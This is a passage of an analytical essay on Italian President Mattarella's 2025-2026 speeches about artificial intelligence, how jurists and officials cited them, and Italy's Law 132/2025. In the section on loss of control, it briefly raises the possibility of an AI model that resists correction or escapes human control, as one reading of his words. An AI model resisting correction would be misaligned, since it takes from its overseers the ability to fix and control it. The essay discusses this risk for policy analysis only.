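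At the same audience he said that political decisions of the moment cannot override the inviolable rights of the person and the fundamental principles of the legal order, because these express human dignity. The phrase "inviolable rights" comes from Article 2 of the Constitution, and "Fundamental principles" is the heading of its first twelve articles. The Constitutional Court has held since 1988 that even a constitutional amendment cannot overturn the supreme principles of that order. Mattarella therefore wants states to gain power over companies without gaining power over people's rights. Il Giornale extends his point to the new digital powers, which may not override rights either. Mattarella probably agrees, but in that sentence he mentioned only political decisions.

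### Loss of control or private power?

The September statements could be about people losing control of AI, which is what worried Amodei, or about misuse and the power of a few companies. The letter supports the second reading because it links the threat to people's central place with wider disparities and does not mention control. Sky TG24 placed the letter beside Amodei's post, but Mattarella did not refer to Amodei in the passages it quotes. The letter's date proves little, since 14 September is the pope's birthday.

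His words to the jurists are harder to interpret. He wanted states to recover authority over private bodies, a complaint he had been making since 2023, so "machinery" could mean the companies that own it. It could also mean the automation of young people's jobs, which he had discussed in Venice. But he said that the machines might take the future away. If he was worried only about their owners, he could easily have said so, as he had just done. He had also asked for human control of technology in his January 2024 letter to Pope Francis, long before Amodei's post.

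"Hand over" could also mean that people lose control of decisions by giving them away, without any machine escaping or disobeying. A government would hand over part of the future in this sense if it let software decide who gets a benefit or a hospital bed, then forgot how to decide without it. In Bari in 2024, Mattarella had asked which decisions people can delegate and which must stay in human hands. This reading takes his reference to machines seriously without attributing to him a theory about self-improving AI.

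In October he was more explicit. At the Quirinale, while presenting the Stars of Merit for Labour, an honour for long-serving employees, he warned of "improper and uncontrolled" risks if AI was not suitably regulated, according to a report by the news agency AGI in Zazoom's *Mattarella* (2026). This phrase could still mean misuse. On 26 October, opening the festival of the Italian regions in Florence, he called for curbs on a frantic race among a few competitors, as Italpress' *IA, Mattarella "Frenare competizione esasperata tra pochi soggetti"* (2026) reports. According to TG Toscana's *IA, Mattarella* (2026), he said that developing models through machine learning could lead to a loss of control over technological processes, a risk that the big technology companies themselves sometimes acknowledge. He added that science cannot at present foresee the effects of the race.

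The remark about the companies' own admissions fits Amodei's post, though others in the industry had made similar admissions. It shows that by late October Mattarella accepted loss of control as a risk in its own right, but it doesn't prove that he meant the same thing six weeks earlier. Most likely, he was mainly concerned in September with private power and with people surrendering decisions, and had added the technical risk by October. The phrase "technological processes" is still vague and could refer to a model that resists correction or an industry that nobody can steer.

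The two dangers Mattarella raised in Florence, private power and loss of control over AI, were also connected. If a few companies race each other and no public authority can slow them down, each has a reason to release or build on systems it does not fully understand. Private power then becomes one of the causes of losing control, so rules for companies are part of the remedy for both. Much of the speech still dealt with familiar dangers. According to TG Toscana, he warned that AI could let a few dominate at the expense of the rights and dignity of many, and that false news already steers people's opinions and decisions.

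Mattarella's remedy had changed less than his diagnosis. TG Toscana's *Mattarella a Firenze per il Festival delle Regioni* (2026) reports that he again thought it wrong to fear or reject useful tools, and praised the EU for rules that can direct AI's development and, where necessary, limit its applications. He named the constitutional principles of subsidiarity, differentiation and adequacy, but he was talking about how regions and other local bodies should cooperate. European rules can restrict what companies sell in Europe, but they have much less influence over a race between laboratories in America and China.

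Curbing the race is also hard to reconcile with his wish, repeated in December 2025, for Europe to play an autonomous role in AI. A European competitor would widen the group of leading companies, but it would also add one more company that had to agree to slow down. Mattarella could answer that a European model built for transparency and security would not need to be first, but it would then have to compete for customers against more capable models from faster rivals.

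On 26 November he gave a short greeting at the opening of the academic year at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome. According to Radiocor's *Mattarella*, he warned that human intelligence might retreat before its new tools, when governing them requires more ability, preparation and intellectual strength, and he credited the warning to Leo XIV. This danger could arise without a reckless company or an uncontrollable machine. Sky TG24's *Mattarella* (2026) reports that he also shared the pope's alarm at a return of the will to dominate and of barbarism between states, but that was a comment on international relations.

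Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, connected the two subjects at the same ceremony by asking universities to defend human dignity in the face of both AI and the "logic of domination", according to InfoVaticana's *Parolin pide a las universidades defender la dignidad humana ante la IA* (2026). Mattarella's point about intelligence was closer to the Tocqueville passage he had read out in March. People who let a machine do their thinking may remain in the childhood Tocqueville feared, even if the company that owns the machine obeys every rule.

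## How jurists, officials and commentators have judged the speeches

Jurists and officials who cite Mattarella on AI mostly do so to support their own arguments, which reach different conclusions. An early example is *Le sfide dell'intelligenza artificiale*, a January 2025 report by Giovanni Guzzetta, a professor of constitutional law, for the Einaudi Foundation, a liberal think tank in Rome. Guzzetta objects that judges, legislators and the public see AI mainly as a threat to fundamental rights. Once people frame the question as business interests against human dignity, he writes, business has to give way under Article 41. But he says AI can also help people exercise their rights, including those to health, education, legal defence and even life, since it can help prevent accidents on building sites. He therefore argues for a "right to innovation", which regulators would weigh against privacy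 and the other rights that AI threatens. He bases this right on the full development of the human person in Article 3, so he starts from much the same ideas as Mattarella.

Citing the Las Palmas speech in support, Guzzetta warns that a purely defensive approach leads to hasty regulation, which widens the development gaps between regions of the world and harms countries' technological sovereignty and cultural identity. Mattarella did link sovereignty with culture in that speech, but Guzzetta added the idea that regulation could be to blame. Mattarella was worried about American programs and English-language data, and he praised the AI Act.

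### Antonini and the Venice Commission

Luca Antonini, vice president of the Constitutional Court, drew on Mattarella for nearly the opposite purpose on 9 June 2026, speaking in Mattarella's presence at a seminar held by the Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura, the governing body of the Italian judiciary. *Stato di diritto e intelligenza artificiale* (Antonini, 2026) discusses *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), a list of questions for judging how far a country respects the rule of law. The checklist is from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional matters.

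Antonini said that until recently the purpose of the rule of law was essentially to stop holders of public power, above all governments, from abusing it. The commission has kept that purpose and added a concern about the accumulation of technological power, mostly by private companies in some ways comparable in strength to sovereign states. Antonini said Mattarella had expressed this concern "very lucidly" several times, and quoted his remark of 2 June that AI must not turn from a potentially immense benefit into a source of "conditioning and unhappiness". The quotation was an odd choice, because Mattarella's complaint on the same occasion about the "privatisation of public powers" is much closer to the commission's point.

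Antonini then distinguished two dangers. One is the state's use of AI, for example to intercept data on a mass scale or to help parliaments and courts decide. He saw advantages too, since tax inspectors could use AI to find people who declare no assets but show off luxury cars on social media. The safeguards are transparency, a person who answers for the decision, checks for discriminatory bias, and a human decision-maker who is free to reject the machine's proposal. The other danger, which he thought might be more insidious, comes from companies whose knowledge, money and political influence let them intrude on democracy.

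Antonini argued that this power is not neutral and that large platforms affect ordinary citizens much as public authorities do. He concluded that states should adapt the checks and balances that restrain governments to the digital world. One such check is a free press, whose journalists are legally responsible for what they write and have been called the watchdogs of democracy by courts, whereas a platform's algorithms may promote whatever attracts more users. Antonini cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of Myanmar, where Facebook's algorithms spread hatred of the Muslim minority. He thought Harari exaggerated only a little in calling the result the first genocide decided by an artificial intelligence. He also recalled a distinction that Pius XII drew at Christmas 1944 between a people, which democracy needs, and a mass, which is its enemy. Mattarella draws a similar contrast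 between citizens and users.

Finally, Antonini compared Google Italia, which has about 250 employees and nearly a billion euros in revenue, with the public broadcaster Rai, which has about 13,000 employees and 2.5 billion in revenue. He feared that Rai could not survive this competition without public support and adequate rules. He concluded that the rule of law now depends largely on independent authorities with enough money and power to prevent this. The comparison is weak because he called the two revenues almost equivalent, although by his own figures Rai's is about two and a half times as large. A broadcaster that makes programmes also needs more staff than a firm that sells advertising.

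The rest of his argument has firmer support. The Venice Commission holds that the rule of law is about "regulating major concentrations of power, whatever their origins", though it does not treat every large firm as a state. In its view, market forces and freedom of contract are not enough when a company performs public tasks, exercises power like a state's or could threaten core elements of democracy and human rights. Such companies need regulation by an elected legislature and supervision by the courts. The Commission also asks whether the law requires AI providers to assess risks, holds them responsible for malfunctions where appropriate and subjects them to independent oversight.

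Antonini, speaking at a seminar and not in a judgment, called the change almost an "ontological leap". The commission more modestly maintains that the rule of law has always had a horizontal dimension, applying between private parties as well. It cites competition, consumer and labour law as examples of how states already regulate private conduct. Verfassungsblog (2026) describes the new text as more sensitive to that dimension, which seems about right. The commission offers its checklist as an aid to assessment, not as a set of requirements.

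He nevertheless connected Mattarella's complaint to a test for when a company is powerful enough to need constitutional restraints. Mattarella had protested since 2023 that technology companies escape public control, but he had not offered such a test. Under the commission's test, a company meets that threshold if its decisions affect ordinary citizens as a public authority's would. A court or legislature could apply this to a search engine or a chatbot, though the answer would still be open to argument.

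### Reactions to the Venice speech and after

On 19 June, two days after Mattarella spoke in Venice, Il Foglio (2026) published a comment by Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffè, who teaches at Bocconi University's business school. Carnevale Maffè credited Mattarella with raising the West's most radical problem of political philosophy since 1648, the year of the Peace of Westphalia, from which people often date the modern sovereign state. But he treated the president's appeal as only a starting point that others would have to build on.

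Fabio Panetta, governor of the Bank of Italy, used the same speech on 2 July to argue for adopting AI. In *Finance for innovation and artificial intelligence as drivers of development*, Panetta (2026) wanted Italian firms to adopt it widely and soon to revive productivity. He cited Mattarella and Leo XIV for the view that AI must serve people, the dignity of work, responsibility and freedom. Only then, he argued, would people see change as an opportunity, not a threat. He shared Mattarella's concern about inequality and did not want a few firms, sectors or regions to keep the benefits. He did not discuss the passages on sovereignty and on companies that disregard every rule.

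Il Foglio's *Notes to Mattarella on the relationship between journalism and AI* (2026) was more critical. The newspaper had its AI system write the column in answer to his Ventaglio speech about "clones of news". The column agrees that there can be no news without journalists but finds his conclusion too harsh. It argues that AI should not become a scapegoat, because newsrooms were copying and pasting, and disguising press releases as articles, long before they had AI, and an editor still decides what to publish. This is fair about blame, and it agrees with what Mattarella said in Venice about responsibility. But it does not answer his worry about endless multiplication, because a machine can copy far more than a careless newsroom could, at almost no cost.

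In September, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni called for global rules on AI. Mattarella had asked for global governance in January 2024, but the similarity does not show that he influenced her.

### Law 132/2025

Meloni's government had already proposed a national law on AI, and parts of it resemble Mattarella's speeches. The first aim of Parlamento italiano's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) is the correct, transparent and responsible use of AI "in an anthropocentric dimension". Article 3 requires AI to respect people's autonomy and power to decide, and humans to be able to supervise it and intervene. It also protects democratic debate from unlawful interference, whoever causes it.

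In Bari, Mattarella had asked whether a machine could replace a doctor or a judge. Under Article 7 of Parliament's AI law, medical decisions remain with doctors, and under Article 15 only judges may interpret the law, assess evidence and issue rulings. When a public office uses AI, a person remains solely responsible for the outcome. Article 11 forbids uses of AI at work that conflict with human dignity, protects workers' "inviolable rights" and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI.

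The word "anthropocentric" came from the EU's AI Act, not from the Quirinale. Burelli (2026), in *Commento all'art. 1*, points out that the Italian law's aims repeat those of the Act, whose first article uses the same adjective in Italian. She worries that people will mistake a European rule for a national one, and might then not realise that they can invoke it against a conflicting Italian law.

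Mattarella did not write the bill either. Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, presented it on 20 May 2024, five months before the Bari speech, and Parliament amended it before approving the final text on 17 September 2025. Mattarella promulgated it six days later. By his own test, this shows at most that he saw no evident conflict with the Constitution.

The law is weakest on corporate power, the subject Mattarella raises most often. Its general principles set no limit on how much power one company may hold, although Article 5 commits the state to favouring an open and competitive market. Article 3 rules out any new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act, partly because an EU regulation is supposed to apply uniformly and leaves national parliaments little room for additions. Article 6 excludes national security and defence from the law's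 general scope. Work in those fields must still respect constitutional rights and democratic life, AI development must still meet standards such as reliability, security and transparency, and separate data protection rules apply. These provisions do not directly address the weapons Mattarella had mentioned to Pope Francis.

Enforcement is another gap. Parliament gave supervision mainly to the national cybersecurity agency and the promotion of AI mainly to the agency for digital administration. Both are government agencies, whereas Antonini and the Venice Commission want independent bodies with adequate resources. The independent data protection authority keeps its existing powers. Public offices have to meet their new duties with their current staff and money.

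### Objections and replies

Carnevale Maffè's image of the missing bricks suggests one objection: Mattarella's principles are too general to decide cases. If a diagnostic system makes fewer mistakes than a hospital's doctors, respect for human judgement favours letting a doctor overrule it, but the patient's right to health may favour following the system. Both sides can claim to put the person first. Guzzetta makes a similar complaint about AI policy in general, calling the usual formula of great opportunities and great risks "perhaps excessively evasive". He was not referring to Mattarella, but Mattarella often uses the formula.

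Mattarella partly conceded the point in Venice, where he told the EU to move from principles to concrete decisions. He could add that a president should leave those decisions to elected legislators. General principles can also have practical effects in law. The Constitutional Court derived the protection of conscience from Article 2, and the Venice Commission turned the idea of limited power into specific questions for governments. But the Court and the commission worked out those specifics themselves, which Mattarella has not done for his own principles.

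Another objection is that emphasising rules may slow European innovation. Mario Draghi, a former prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, raised it in his report on European competitiveness, which Guzzetta quotes at length. Draghi called the aims of the EU's data protection law and the AI Act laudable, but feared that their complexity and overlaps would shut European firms out of early advances in AI. He saw an unavoidable trade-off between stronger safeguards set in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment. Draghi and Guzzetta were writing about European regulation, not Mattarella, and Guzzetta treats Mattarella as an ally.

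In Venice Mattarella said that societies should resolve the old conflict between the benefits and threats of technology by governing change wisely to enhance its "immense positive effects", not by demonising it. He also wanted Italy, Spain and Portugal to strengthen their systems of innovation. Panetta's argument supports his position, because people may adopt AI more readily if they expect it to serve them. The European Commission, in a white paper that Guzzetta also quotes, named lack of trust as one of the main obstacles to adoption.

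Trust is a reason to have rules, but it does not justify every rule Europe has. Draghi complained about duplication and uncertainty, and Mattarella did not say in Venice which rules he would simplify. Legislators have gone further. The Italian Parliament declined to add duties for AI developers, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Burelli discusses this delay as a proposal.

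The remaining objection is that presidential appeals please everyone because they are not binding. Razzante (2025) made part of this argument in *Mattarella ecumenico, mette d'accordo destra e sinistra*, a comment on the televised message of 31 December 2024. He observed that the centre-right applauded Mattarella's references to patriotism and the centre-left his references to peace and social justice, and concluded that the president "pleases everyone". He did not attribute this to the message being non-binding, and he did not mention AI. Nor was he hostile to the message, as he hoped its conciliatory tone would improve relations between government and opposition.

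The way others have used the AI speeches gives the objection some support. Guzzetta cited Mattarella to argue against hasty regulation, Antonini to argue for firmer control over companies, and Panetta to argue for faster adoption.

Some of what Mattarella says about AI should still displease people. His reproach in Venice to the EU's governments applied to Italy's too, and companies that benefit from weak oversight have reason to dislike the September appeal reported in il Giornale. Criticising the technology giants carries little political risk in Italy, though, because most of the largest are American. He is right that a president should not dictate laws to Parliament, but he could probably be more specific without doing so, for instance by saying which protections in the AI Act he considers essential to human dignity.
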